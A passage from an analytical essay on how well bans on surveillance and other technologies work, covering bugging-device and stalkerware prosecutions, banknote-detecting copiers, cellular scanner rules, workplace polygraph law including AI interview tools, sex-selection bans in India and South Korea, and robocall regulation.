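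In 2024 the legislature amended the act so that a company that repeatedly takes the same data from the same person by the same method commits one violation. On April 1, 2026, a federal appeals court applied the amendment to cases already under way, reasoning that it changed the remedy but not what the law requires. The law firm Vedder (2026) thinks the ruling also supports defendants who argue that judges may award less than the fixed sums.

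The amendment matters a great deal to employers but hardly at all to face search companies, which profit from scanning many people rather than one person many times. At $1,000 per person, Facebook's 6.9 million class members would still have had a claim for $6.9 billion. Another bill, introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in its 2023–24 session, would have gone much further by tying damages to actual losses. Since a face scan seldom causes a measurable loss, that would have removed most of the deterrent. Very large penalties for minor breaches helped create pressure for such bills, and a legislature trying to relieve employers could easily have removed the deterrent for face search companies as well.

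### Insurers

When a company is insured, its insurer may pay the damages. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that an insurer had to defend a tanning salon accused of passing a customer's fingerprint data to an outside firm. The salon's ordinary business policy covered publishing material that violates someone's privacy, and the judges held that sharing the data with a single firm counted as publishing it. In 2023 a federal appeals court likewise required an insurer to defend Wynndalco, a small technology firm accused of helping to supply Clearview's software to the Chicago police. The insurer had relied on a vaguely worded exclusion for breaches of statutes. Later that year an Illinois appeals court disagreed with the federal court's reading of such an exclusion.

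Insurance can weaken a law by spreading one company's penalty across everyone who pays premiums. It can also strengthen the law if the insurer asks to see consent forms before selling a policy, since an underwriter can inspect thousands of small firms that no lawyer would sue.

Many insurers explicitly excluded biometric claims, and they are now doing something similar with AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Sellers notes that a 230-page complaint about Meta's glasses combines wiretapping claims with allegations of a defective product. Different policies usually cover these two kinds of claim, so insurers may argue about which of them, if any, has to pay.

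An insurance exclusion increases deterrence for a company as rich as Meta but can reduce it for a small firm. Without a policy to pay the damages, a suit against the small firm may bring in less than it costs, so fewer lawyers will take the case and the firm is less likely to have to pay.

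## Control of the firms that make and sell the technology

Lawsuits do little against one person with a hidden recorder, so it may be easier to act against the seller. Suppose an agency can carry out twenty investigations a year. It could investigate each of ten vendors twice, whereas each of ten million users would have a one-in-500,000 chance of being investigated that year. Vendors also gain less from each breach than users do, perhaps $50 on a $200 recorder, so a penalty too weak to deter the man in the earlier example may be enough to deter the shop that sold him the recorder.

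Stopping the vendors also raises every user's costs. Someone who can't buy a recorder and would have to pay a specialist $6,000 to build one will probably give up without anyone having to catch him.

Controlling vendors works only if there are few of them and courts can fine them, jail their managers or seize their stock. The banned product or function must also be distinguishable from lawful ones, because few legislatures would ban tape recorders to stop eavesdropping. Proposals to regulate the few companies that develop the most capable AI models rest on the same reasoning.

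### Devices "primarily useful" for eavesdropping

Section 2512 of Title III (18 U.S.C. § 2512) makes it a crime to manufacture, possess, sell, ship or advertise a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Telephone companies, governments and their contractors are exempt in the normal course of their work.

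The Senate committee's 1968 report gave examples of banned devices, which the statute itself does not list. They include a transmitter shaped like a martini olive, a "spike mike" for listening through walls, and microphones disguised as wristwatches, cuff links or staplers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, a guide for prosecutors, repeats these examples. The committee exempted the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events.

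Under this test, a device is illegal only if its principal use is secret listening. A vendor can't avoid liability by pointing to an innocent use, and small size alone does not make a device illegal. The committee wanted to cover only "a relatively narrow category of devices" and leave the electronics industry alone.

Two cases from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit show when section 2512 covers a modified device. In *United States v. Harrell* (1993), the defendant had replaced chips in satellite television decoders so that people could watch channels they had not paid for. The court upheld his conviction because he had permanently changed what the decoders were for. It contrasted this with a 1978 case in which burglars had attached clips to an ordinary amplifier to find the telephone wire that carried a silent alarm. Section 2512 did not apply there because, without the clips,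 the amplifier was the same as any other.

The test also lets through most cameras with microphones. In 1999, CCTV Corp. asked whether it could import ball-shaped security cameras that transmitted sound, mainly to sell to a telephone company. In *18 U.S.C. 2510, 2512* (1999), U.S. Customs and Border Protection accepted that someone might use the cameras secretly, but allowed them in because they looked like security cameras and the company could have made them smaller. Section 2512 therefore can't be the reason shop cameras don't record sound.

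The committee's examples of banned devices included a microphone disguised as a watch, but a watch that listens to conversations is now an ordinary consumer product. Apple's watch has many other uses and is not disguised as something else, so it is very probably outside the ban. Section 2512 does, however, make it illegal to advertise any device, including a general-purpose one, by promoting it for secret interception.

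### The Spy Factory

The largest prosecution under section 2512 was of the Spy Factory, a retail chain that opened in San Antonio, Texas, in 1989 and had 16 stores around the country. The Customs Service began investigating imported bugging devices in 1993. Its undercover agents bought equipment from the chain, and in April 1995 it searched 40 surveillance shops, including Spy Factory branches, in 24 cities. Prosecutors alleged that the Spy Factory had bought more than $1.5 million of devices from a Tokyo firm and used false invoices to hide their value. The charges against the company, its owner and two managers eventually reached 70 counts.

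In *United States v. Spy Factory, Inc.* (1997), the defendants argued that section 2512 was too vague to enforce. Sonia Sotomayor, then a trial judge in the Southern District of New York and later a Supreme Court justice, rejected the argument. She acknowledged being troubled that the section, unlike a similar law on drug paraphernalia, did not list the prohibited devices. But agents had found an article mentioning the Senate report at the company's headquarters, with a note from the general manager attached, so he could not easily claim ignorance.

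Section 2512 was harder to reconcile with the federal one-party consent rule. Someone who wears a microphone in a cuff link is normally part of the conversation, so the recording is legal. Sotomayor rejected the defendants' argument that Congress could not have meant to ban a device that people would mostly use lawfully. She read "surreptitious" to mean without the consent of everyone in the conversation, and found that Congress had banned some devices with lawful uses in order to cut off the supply of devices for unlawful uses. People could still record their own conversations with an ordinary, more cumbersome tape recorder.

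The ban on devices is broader than the ban on conduct, which makes enforcement easier because investigators don't have to find out what a customer did with the microphone. It also burdens people who would have recorded lawfully.

The defence also brought products from Radio Shack and Hammacher Schlemmer to court and argued that they were virtually indistinguishable from the Spy Factory's. Prosecutors would not say that Radio Shack's were illegal, and customs officials in Seattle had returned some of the seized devices. Sotomayor thought it reasonable to pursue the Spy Factory first because its name and marketing attracted customers who wanted to break the law. A vendor's marketing is useful evidence of what a product is for, but it is easy to change, and a careful seller can sell the same microphone as a baby monitor.

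The defendants pleaded guilty in 1997. The owner, Ronald Kimball, received 51 months in prison, forfeited $2.3 million and agreed to close every store in what was the country's biggest retail chain for bugging equipment. The government could not have shut down the chain by pursuing its customers one at a time. It could reach Kimball because he was in Texas, had shops that agents could search and owned property worth seizing.

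### Spyware for phones

Few sellers of phone spyware are so exposed. Their products, which critics call stalkerware, are apps that a buyer installs on someone else's unattended phone, usually a partner's. The app hides itself and sends the phone's messages, photographs and location to a website where the buyer can view them. Smartphones have many lawful uses, but the app may be useful only for secret surveillance, so it fits section 2512 better than most modern equipment does.

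The first criminal case over a spyware app concerned StealthGenie, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App*. The app cost between $100 and $200 a year and could intercept calls or turn a phone into a live microphone. More than 65% of its users had likely bought it to monitor romantic partners, according to the indictment described in the ABA Journal's *Maker of eavesdropping and surveillance app indicted*. Its creator, Hammad Akbar, lived in Lahore, but agents arrested him in Los Angeles in September 2014. He pleaded guilty that November. A judge fined him $500,000 and ordered him to hand over the source code, VOA reported. A federal court also permanently banned the app's sale and use, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Shuts Down Spyware Product Permanently*.

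Nobody else was convicted of selling stalkerware in the United States for more than eleven years. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes the next case, against Bryan Fleming, who ran pcTattletale from Michigan. His website warned customers against illegal use but promoted the app as a way to catch cheating partners, and he appeared in a YouTube video explaining that the phone's owner would not be able to see the app. A federal agent posed first as a marketer and then as a woman who wanted to install the app on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help her. The agent paid $99.99 to monitor three devices.

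Agents arrested Fleming in December 2022 and released him the next day. He kept selling until 2024, when a hacker broke into his systems, defaced the website and published customer data, according to heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court*. In April 2026 a judge fined him $5,000 and sentenced him to the one day he had already served, as Smalley reported in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*.

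Fleming told the court that he gained about 1,200 customers a year. If each paid $99.99, he took in roughly $120,000 a year, and the fine equaled about two weeks' revenue. The hacker counted 138,000 customers, which would make the fine trivial. Fleming must also forfeit assets connected with the crime, and the felony conviction is itself a punishment. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation expects the case to frighten other American sellers. But no victim submitted a statement to the court, and the sentence would do little to deter a seller who weighed the risks against the profits. Akbar had not gone to prison either, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*.

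Investigators had been looking at more than 100 stalkerware websites since June 2021. If each site were a separate business, one conviction would put the punishment rate below 1%. The true rate per seller is probably higher, because one group often runs many brands. An investigation described by the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a network of Android spyware apps with identical websites. The apps supposedly belonged to American companies, but the same people controlled them all, and the network affected at least 400,000 people.

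Prosecutors seem to use section 2512 for little else. TRAC, a Syracuse University group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions in fiscal 2026 on its page *18 USC Sec. 2512*. That count may not cover the full year, and it probably includes Fleming's case.

Part of the reason is that the sellers are abroad or hard to identify. In *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years*, the journalist Whittaker describes operators who used fake American passports to get around money-laundering checks. *Stalkerware Data Breach* (Apostol, 2026) reports that a leak in February 2026 exposed the payment records of more than 500,000 customers of a Ukrainian vendor. American courts could reach Akbar only because he travelled to California. The Federal Trade Commission can act against American firms without a criminal trial, and in 2021 it barred SpyFone and its chief executive from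 the surveillance business, but it also has difficulty reaching sellers overseas.

Hackers have been a greater danger to these businesses than prosecutors have. Whittaker counts at least 26 stalkerware operations that have been breached or have exposed their data since 2017. In 2025 a flaw in three linked apps, Spyzie, Cocospy and Spyic, exposed about 3.2 million customers' email addresses, and the apps later went offline, according to Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025). Breaches are a poor substitute for enforcement because they also expose victims' messages and photographs.

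### Is phone spyware becoming rarer?

The longest series of figures comes from the security company Kaspersky, which counts customers whose phones had stalkerware on them. Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2020) reports 40,386 affected users in 2018 and 67,500 in 2019. The count was nearly 30,000 in 2022 and 31,031 in 2023. Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don't recognize it* (2026) gives more than 34,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. That is about 17,000 a year, a quarter of the 2019 level.

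The fall may be partly real, since a survey Galperin worked on found 17 stalkerware products on sale in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. But Kaspersky counts only its own users, and it may have fewer of them since the American government banned the sale of its software in 2024. The ban can't explain much of the fall, because Americans were only 5.6% of the affected users in 2019, though Kaspersky may also have lost customers elsewhere. Another security company, Avast, measured a 239% rise in the risk of encountering stalkerware over three years, according to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Report shows stalkerware is not declining*.

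The leaked customer lists suggest much wider use of stalkerware than Kaspersky's counts do. Even if many of the 3.2 million addresses in the 2025 breach were duplicates or belonged to people who never used the app, three products had more customers than the number of affected phones Kaspersky found worldwide. Section 2512 has probably kept stalkerware out of shops and away from reputable companies, and the large app stores also prohibit it. But anyone with a credit card can buy it, so it is not suppressed the way tapping for hire is.

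### Copiers that refuse banknotes

Central banks have had more cooperation from manufacturers. Counterfeiters once needed a printing press and the skill to use it. Colour photocopiers, and later scanners and cheap inkjet printers, let an office worker make a passable copy. In response, copier makers began building in circuits that recognise banknotes and prevent the machine from producing a usable copy.

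Central banks extended the idea to home computers through the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group. The group developed software that recognises protected notes and supplies it to makers of printers, scanners and image-editing programs, while keeping the method secret. The public learned of it largely by accident in early 2004, when users of Adobe's Photoshop noticed that the latest version would not open pictures of money. Adobe confirmed that it had added the central banks' software. The group officially announced the system that March and stressed that it could not track what people did with their computers.

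No American law required any of this. European officials considered making such software compulsory but seem to have settled for voluntary adoption. Manufacturers had little to lose, since hardly anyone buys a printer to copy money, and blocking such copies could only spare them embarrassment. A stalkerware company that removed the secret monitoring from its product would have nothing left to sell. What vendors must give up may matter as much as how many of them there are, and it explains why printer manufacturers agreed to a request from central banks while spyware sellers did not comply with Congress even under threat of prison.

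Banknotes are also unusually easy to detect. A central bank decides what its notes look like, can add features for machines to recognise, and can supply every manufacturer with the same detector. Few lawful users want an exact copy. The gun parts that some state legislators want 3D printers to refuse to make have no such standard appearance. Even banknote detectors sometimes block lawful images. American law allows colour pictures of money for purposes such as advertising, within limits on size, but software may refuse to open a designer's file even when it follows the rules.

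The counterfeiting statistics do not show that the detection system stopped people from printing money at home. According to Secret Service figures reported in 2014, digital printers produced less than 1% of the counterfeit American currency recovered in 1995 and nearly 60% of the $88.7 million recovered in 2013. Amateur copying grew greatly while manufacturers were adopting detection, because printers became cheaper and better and some of the equipment and software in use lacked the detector.

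But counterfeits remained rare as a share of all money. About $1.2 trillion of American currency was in circulation in 2013, so the counterfeits recovered that year amounted to roughly $1 in every $13,500. In the euro area, banks and police withdrew about 554,000 counterfeit notes in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes.

Detection by machines is only one possible reason, because central banks redesigned their notes in the same period, adding holograms, colour-changing ink and, in some countries, plastic in place of paper. Canada's experience suggests that these changes mattered more. Counterfeiting there peaked in 2004, at about 470 fakes for every million genuine notes, and fell to less than a tenth of that by 2010. During those years the Bank of Canada issued more secure notes and taught shopkeepers to check them, while the police pursued the larger counterfeiters. Checking a hologram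 can expose a fake whatever machine made it. The restrictions on copiers and software probably deter people who would print a few notes on impulse, but they do little against professionals with printing presses.

### Radios that could hear cellular calls

Early mobile phones transmitted speech as ordinary analogue radio, so anyone with a scanner of the kind hobbyists use to listen to police and aircraft could hear nearby calls. In 1986 Congress made it illegal to listen deliberately to cellular calls, but the law was almost unenforceable against listeners because a scanner, unlike a jammer, can be used at home without transmitting anything or affecting the call.

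In 1992 Congress instructed the FCC to stop approving scanners that could receive the cellular frequencies, that a buyer could readily alter to do so, or that had decoders to turn digital cellular signals back into speech. From April 1994, companies could no longer make such scanners in the United States or import them. Cellular calls occupied a known range of frequencies, so manufacturers could block that range and leave the rest of the radio working. Hobbyists complained, but they could still listen to almost everything else.

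Mainstream manufacturers complied, and scanners sold in American shops did not cover the cellular range. Nobody measured eavesdropping before or after the ban. The ban did not affect scanners people already owned, and a determined listener could find an older or foreign model. In December 1996 John and Alice Martin, a Florida couple, used a scanner to record a conference call between House Speaker Newt Gingrich and other Republican leaders, including John Boehner, who was on a mobile phone in his car. The couple gave the tape to Jim McDermott, a Democratic congressman, and it reached the newspapers.

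Investigators identified the Martins easily because the couple had told the press what they had done. A listener who kept quiet would almost certainly not have been caught. The Martins pleaded guilty and paid fines of $500 each. Boehner sued McDermott for disclosing the call, and after a decade of litigation the courts ordered McDermott to pay $60,000 in damages and Boehner's legal costs.

The affair led to a House hearing in 1997, where a demonstration showed how quickly someone could modify a shop-bought scanner to pick up cellular calls. The FCC tightened its rules in 1999 so that new models would be harder to alter. By then the phone companies were replacing their analogue networks with digital ones. These sent speech as a coded stream that an ordinary scanner could not play, and most also encrypted it. The companies switched mainly to carry more calls and to stop thieves from copying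 the identity codes that analogue phones broadcast and charging calls to other people's accounts. The FCC allowed companies to shut down the last analogue networks in February 2008.

Digital transmission protected callers from old, foreign and modified scanners, which the 1992 law could not do. The law probably reduced casual listening in the years before the switch to digital, when tens of millions of Americans were using phones that anyone with the right radio could overhear, but the switch itself did far more to protect callers.

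For a long time, makers of equipment that intercepts digital calls sold it mostly to police forces and intelligence agencies, which section 2512 permits, at prices that kept private buyers out. That barrier has weakened as radios have become general-purpose devices controlled by software. In 2010 a researcher at a hacking conference in Las Vegas intercepted calls from phones in the audience with a homemade base station that cost about $1,500. The researcher built it from an ordinary laptop, a radio made for experimenters and free software. A ban on eavesdropping devices would not have kept any of these parts off the market.

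## Demand, lawful substitutes and social norms

Printer makers agreed to block copies of banknotes partly because few of their customers wanted to make any. Weak demand helps a ban because there are fewer people to catch and a smaller penalty can deter each of them. Sometimes demand falls for reasons unrelated to the ban, as when no-fault divorce made tapes of unfaithful spouses less useful.

A good lawful substitute also weakens demand, because B in the model is the gain over the best lawful alternative. American employers who lost the right to use lie detectors in 1988 could buy a cheap replacement, but Indian couples who wanted to be sure of having a son had no such substitute.

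### Lie detectors at work

A polygraph records blood pressure, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In the version most employers used on job applicants, the examiner treated it as a sign of lying if an applicant reacted more strongly to questions about theft or drugs than to neutral questions.

The usual estimate for the 1980s is two million polygraph tests a year. Hanson, in *To Catch a Thief* (1991), quotes its source, a 1987 House report that credits the figure to the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress. According to the House report, use had tripled in ten years and private businesses gave 90% of the tests. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) cites lower outside estimates of just over a million tests a year, including 300,000 for employment. Both sets of figures can be right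 only if testing by employers grew about sixfold in four years.

The number of examiners offers a rough check on the figure of two million tests a year. The Labor Department's first rules under the 1988 Act, reprinted as *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1988), put the number of examiners at more than 3,500. At that number, each examiner would have given about 570 tests a year, or two to three every working day. Workplace tests often took no more than 15 minutes, so two million is plausible, though nobody seems to have counted the tests.

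Few scientists thought polygraph tests could screen workers the way employers wanted. Fear or embarrassment can produce the same reactions as lying, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no adequate evidence that the polygraph worked for screening. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) calculated that even a test with 95% accuracy would wrongly label 47 honest people in every 1,000 as liars. That assumes about 50 of the 1,000 are dishonest. The test would catch 47 or 48 of them, so around half of the people who failed would be honest. One witness estimated that wrong results harmed at least 400,000 honest workers a year.

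Employers also had little evidence that they needed the tests. Twelve states and the District of Columbia already prohibited most private employers from requiring or requesting them, and the committee received no evidence that employee theft was higher there. Employers could get around the state laws, however. When one applicant for a sales job in Maryland refused the test, the employer told him it would assign him to a Virginia store, where he would have to take it.

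### What the 1988 Act did

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act prohibits most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test. The ban covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices. Employers also may not use or ask about test results, which removes most of the reward for breaking the law. Under the original Act, the Labor Department could impose a penalty of up to $10,000, and workers could sue for their jobs and lost pay.

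The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) lists the exemptions. Federal, state and local governments may test their own staff, and the federal government may test certain national security contractors. Security guard firms, armoured car firms and companies that handle controlled drugs may test some applicants. Any employer investigating a specific loss may ask a worker to take a polygraph test if the worker had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

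The last exemption did much to reduce opposition. Trade associations for banks, restaurants, grocers and large retailers had opposed a stricter House bill but endorsed the Senate version, which still allowed investigative tests. Only about 15% of tests were investigative, according to the Senate committee, so the associations were willing to give up most of the testing their members did, which suggests the members did not value it very highly.

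Breaches of the Act are also easy to detect. An employer can't give someone a polygraph test without their knowledge, and a worker who loses a job over the result has a strong reason to complain. In 2019 the Department of Labor announced that a judge had ordered a Phoenix medical clinic to pay $15,000 for asking five employees to take polygraph tests after cash went missing.

There is less evidence of what happened afterwards. Hanson wrote in 1991 that private employers' polygraph testing had been "all but eliminated", but gave no count. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, put the reduction at 85%. That is also the share of tests that the Senate committee had classified as screening, so the figure appears to have been inferred from the statute rather than measured.

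A cruder guess can be based on the Department of Labor's estimate that the Act requires 757,400 notices and records a year. If each lawful test requires four to six of them, private employers give about 125,000 to 190,000 tests a year, less than a tenth of the old total. Illegal tests would not appear in this estimate.

The strongest sign that the law caused the fall is that exempt employers kept testing. Doubts about accuracy helped Congress pass the ban, but exempt employers had access to the same machine and the same discouraging research, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reports that the great majority of American police departments still used polygraphs to screen recruits.

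### Written honesty tests

Private employers kept screening applicants for honesty with written questionnaires. Some ask directly about past theft or attitudes to it, while others ask how often the applicant blushes or makes the bed. Polygraph examiners had developed many of these tests for states that already restricted polygraphs. Congress left written tests out of the Act because the Senate committee had received few complaints about them.

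Hanson cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate of five million written tests a year by 1990, at $6 to $15 each, compared with $40 to $50 for a polygraph. He puts the test publishers' revenue at about $30 million a year, or $6 a test, which is roughly consistent with those figures. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 businesses used the tests, and reported a widespread belief that the ban had revived interest in them.

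Written tests made the polygraph ban much easier to obey. Suppose a polygraph is worth $90 per applicant to an employer and costs $45, while a written test is worth $45 to him and costs $10. His net gain is $45 from the polygraph and $35 from the written test. Without written tests, the ban would cost him $45 per applicant, and a $10,000 penalty would deter him only if his chance of paying it exceeded 0.45%. With written tests, the ban costs him $10, and a chance above 0.1% is enough. The valuations are invented, but the prices are close to the real ones.

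Congress had suppressed the polygraph but not the practice of screening workers for honesty. Whether workers gained depends on which harm matters more. People who fill out a questionnaire are not strapped to a machine or questioned by an interrogator trained to extract confessions. But if the main harm was that unreliable tests cost honest people jobs, that harm may well have grown. Depending on the study, 30% to 60% of people who took a written test failed it. If that rate held for all five million tests given each year, between 1.5 and 3 million people a year were failing. In the studies that checked for theft, 73% to 97% of those who failed were never caught stealing. Some of them may have stolen undetected, and failing did not always cost an applicant the job. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the research could not show whether the tests predicted dishonesty.

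### Lie-detector law and AI interviews

Massachusetts defines a lie-detector test more broadly than Congress did. Its law covers any device or written examination whose results help an examiner judge a person's honesty, and applicants have used that definition to challenge AI hiring tools. Victims can recover at least $500 for each violation.

Brendan Baker applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS in 2021 and recorded a video interview on HireVue's platform. He alleged that software from another company, Affectiva, tracked his facial expressions, and that CVS used the system to score applicants on qualities including "reliability, honesty, and integrity". In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, including a claim that CVS had failed to give him the notice about lie detectors that Massachusetts requires, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS Can't Trim Worker Suit Over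 AI Use Under Lie Detector Law* (2024). Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) reports that the parties then settled individually, so the court never decided whether the interview was a lie-detector test. Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) says the court found that it was, but the ruling only let the case continue.

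Morgan Lewis counted more than 20 suits filed in a year by one New York firm, mostly over the missing notice rather than any test. Lawyers can easily check a job application for the notice, but an applicant cannot see how software scored an interview.

The federal Act might also apply to such tools. The Senate committee said it wanted the definition to cover future devices marketed as able to tell honest people from dishonest ones. Software that judges honesty from a face or voice resembles the banned voice stress analyser. Software that reads typed answers is closer to the written tests that Congress allowed, so an employer worried about the law could switch to that.

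### Sex selection in India

Couples who use ultrasound to avoid having a daughter usually want a son much more than shopkeepers wanted polygraphs. In much of northern and western India, a son traditionally supports his parents in old age and inherits the family land, while a daughter's marriage may require a large dowry. Clinics in the 1980s advertised that a few hundred rupees spent on a test would save a fortune later. The only sure alternative is to keep having children until a boy is born, which is a poor substitute for couples who want a small family.

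The Indian state of Maharashtra prohibited prenatal sex testing in 1988. India's parliament passed a national ban in 1994, which took effect in 1996. Abortion is legal in India on several grounds, so the law targets information about the fetus's sex. Doctors may scan a pregnant woman for medical reasons but may not reveal the sex "by words, signs or in any other manner". Clinics must register. Since 2003 the rules have also covered sex selection before conception. A doctor's first offence carries up to three years in prison.

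Illegal tests are very hard to detect because doctor and patient both want the test and neither will report it. The doctor can convey the result with a smile or a remark about sweets, and a legitimate scan looks the same as an illegal one. Officials in Haryana sent pregnant women as decoys, and in 2006 one of these operations led to what was widely reported as the first prison sentence for a doctor under the Act. By the early 2020s the government had reported just over 600 convictions nationwide. Sonia Bhalotra and Tom Cochrane, in *Where Have All the Young Girls Gone?* (2010), estimated that between 1995 and 2005 Indian parents aborted about 480,000 girls a year because of their sex. Averaged over 25 years, 600 convictions come to 24 a year, or about one for every 20,000 such abortions.

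In a 2011 study in *The Lancet*, Prabhat Jha and colleagues used birth histories from national surveys to show which couples were practising sex selection. When the first child was a girl, the number of girls per 1,000 boys among second children fell from 906 in 1990 to 836 in 2005, compared with a normal ratio of about 950. The ratio did not fall significantly when the first child was a boy. The decline was steeper among educated and wealthier women, who could more easily pay for a scan.

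The ban may still have slowed the fall in the ratio of girls to boys, though it did not stop it. Arindam Nandi and Anil Deolalikar (2013) used the 1991 and 2001 censuses to compare places that first came under a ban in 1996 with Maharashtra, which already had one. They estimated that the national law left 13 to 20 more girls per 1,000 boys among young children than there would have been without it. The national figure for children under seven still fell from 945 to 927. The estimate depends on Maharashtra being a good guide to the rest of the country. Maharashtra's ratio fell from 946 to 913, and if ultrasound spread faster there than elsewhere, the estimate overstates the ban's effect.

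Garima Rastogi and Anisha Sharma, in *Unwanted Daughters* (2022), used the same difference in timing to follow girls into adulthood. They too found that the ban increased the number of girls born. But it also widened the gap between girls' and boys' completion rates by 2.3 percentage points for tenth grade and 3.5 points for twelfth grade. These effects were concentrated in poorer households, which could not afford to evade the law. Parents who had not wanted a daughter apparently spent less on her education.

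Paying parents has not reliably reduced the demand either. From 2002 Haryana gave monthly payments to couples who stopped at one child or at two girls, and paid most for a single girl. S Anukriti (2018) found that the scheme reduced the number of children by 0.9% and the number of daughters by 1.9%. Couples who wanted a small family chose a son even though a daughter would have brought them more money.

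India's sex ratio at birth has improved recently. It rose from 907 girls per 1,000 boys for 2018–2020 to 917 for 2021–2023, according to the Sample Registration System, an official household survey. The latest figure is equivalent to about 109 boys per 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. The Pew Research Center's *India's Sex Ratio at Birth Begins to Normalize* (2022) also reports that the share of Indian women who wanted more sons than daughters fell from 33% in the late 1990s to 15% around 2020.

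### South Korea's return to a normal ratio

In 1987 South Korea banned doctors from revealing a fetus's sex, but the number of boys born for every 100 girls rose from about 109 that year to 116.5 in 1990. Among third children in the early 1990s there were around two boys for every girl, because many couples with two daughters would accept only a son.

In 1990 the government suspended several doctors' licences, and the next year the ratio dropped to 112.4. Enforcement may have caused the drop, or superstition may have raised the 1990 ratio. By tradition, girls born in a Year of the White Horse, as 1990 was, are headstrong and hard to marry off, so more parents than usual may have avoided having a daughter that year. By 1993 the ratio was back above 115.

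South Korea's parliament raised the maximum penalty for identifying or revealing a fetus's sex to three years in prison in 1994. The sex ratio at birth then fell and stayed down, reaching 106.2 boys per 100 girls in 2007 and about 105 in 2024. The timing is consistent with an effect of the harsher penalty, but also with a change in attitudes that had already begun. In surveys by the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, the share of married women who said they must have a son fell from about 40% in 1991 to 26% in 1994 and about 10% by 2006.

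Woojin Chung and Monica Das Gupta (2007) attributed roughly a quarter of this shift to people moving to cities and getting more education, and most of the rest to a change of opinion throughout society, including among rural and less educated women. Parents were relying less on sons to support them in old age, and more women were doing paid work. The law also helped, though more through changes to family law than through the ban on testing. Reforms around 1990 gave daughters equal inheritance rights, and in 2005 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system that made men the legal heads of families.

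In February 2024 the same court struck down what remained of the ban on telling parents the sex, remarking that the preference for sons had greatly weakened. If fear of prosecution had been holding the ratio down, the ratio should have risen afterwards. It did not rise in 2024, but most babies born that year were conceived before the ruling or within a few months of it, so births in 2025 and 2026 are a better test. Gallup's Korean surveys give little reason to expect a reversal. In 1992, 58% of respondents said that if they could have only one child they would want a son, and 10% a daughter. In 2024, 15% wanted a son and 28% a daughter.

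### How law and norms reinforce each other

Laws can change norms. A ban can make refusal easier, since an Indian obstetrician who dislikes sex selection can tell a patient that revealing the sex of the fetus is illegal, which gives less offence than a moral lecture. Equal inheritance gave Korean parents a practical reason to value daughters, and the generation that grew up with it needed less persuading. Norms also help enforce the law, because neighbours and nurses are more likely to report conduct they find shameful, and judges are more willing to punish it. India's ban had little such support at first, since many families saw scanning for sex as ordinary prudence.

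The effects of the law and the norm are therefore hard to separate, and comparing a single country before and after the law can't do it. Repeal is the clearest test. If behaviour stays the same after repeal, the law was no longer needed, although it may have helped create the norm. Where the law is still in force, the behaviour of exempt people, such as the police departments that kept their polygraphs, is evidence of what others might do without it.

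Lawful conduct can also reveal whether people still want what the law forbids. Indian couples who want a son can lawfully keep having children until they have one, then stop. The government's *Economic Survey 2017–18* found that among first children who were also their parents' last, there were 182 boys for every 100 girls. A gap that large shows a strong preference for sons, whether or not doctors disclosed the sex of fetuses.

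People who emigrate keep their preferences, at least for a while, but come under different laws. Using the 2000 United States census, Douglas Almond and Lena Edlund (2008) found about 50% more sons than daughters among the third children of Chinese, Korean and Indian families whose first two children were girls. Illinois and Pennsylvania had by then outlawed sex-selective abortion, but Nandi, Sital Kalantry and Brian Citro (2015) found no associated change in the sex ratio among Asian newborns in either state. Parents still wanted sons, and neither state seriously enforced its law.

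Norms can eventually replace a ban on sex selection because each couple's decision affects only its own family. If 2% of couples still choose a son, the national sex ratio barely moves. But a single face-search firm that ignored the norm could supply thousands of customers.

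## How bans that worked for decades came undone

Hardly anyone in the United States defends automated sales calls, and Congress has strengthened the law against them more than once, but Americans still get billions a year. The law became less effective because the telephone network changed. Any ban depends on conditions that lawmakers do not control, such as how much it costs to break the ban, how easy violators are to trace, and how many firms supply the means. When one of these changes, a ban can *decay*, meaning that it stops restraining people even though its wording and penalties stay the same or become stricter.

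### Automated sales calls

In 1991 Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act to deal with machines that dialled numbers in sequence and played a recorded advertisement. With some exceptions, the Act banned calls to homes in an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient had consented. Recipients of an illegal call could sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

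The national Do Not Call registry followed in 2003. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) runs it, and telemarketers must remove newly listed numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days. In a Harris poll early in 2004, 92% of the people who had signed up reported getting fewer sales calls, and a quarter reported getting none. In 2009 the FTC banned prerecorded sales calls to any number without the recipient's written permission.

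By then internet telephony had made the ban much easier to break. A company with a server could call any American number from any country for about a cent a call. The caller's software chose the number that appeared on the recipient's screen, so callers displayed false local numbers. People who complained usually reported a stranger's number.

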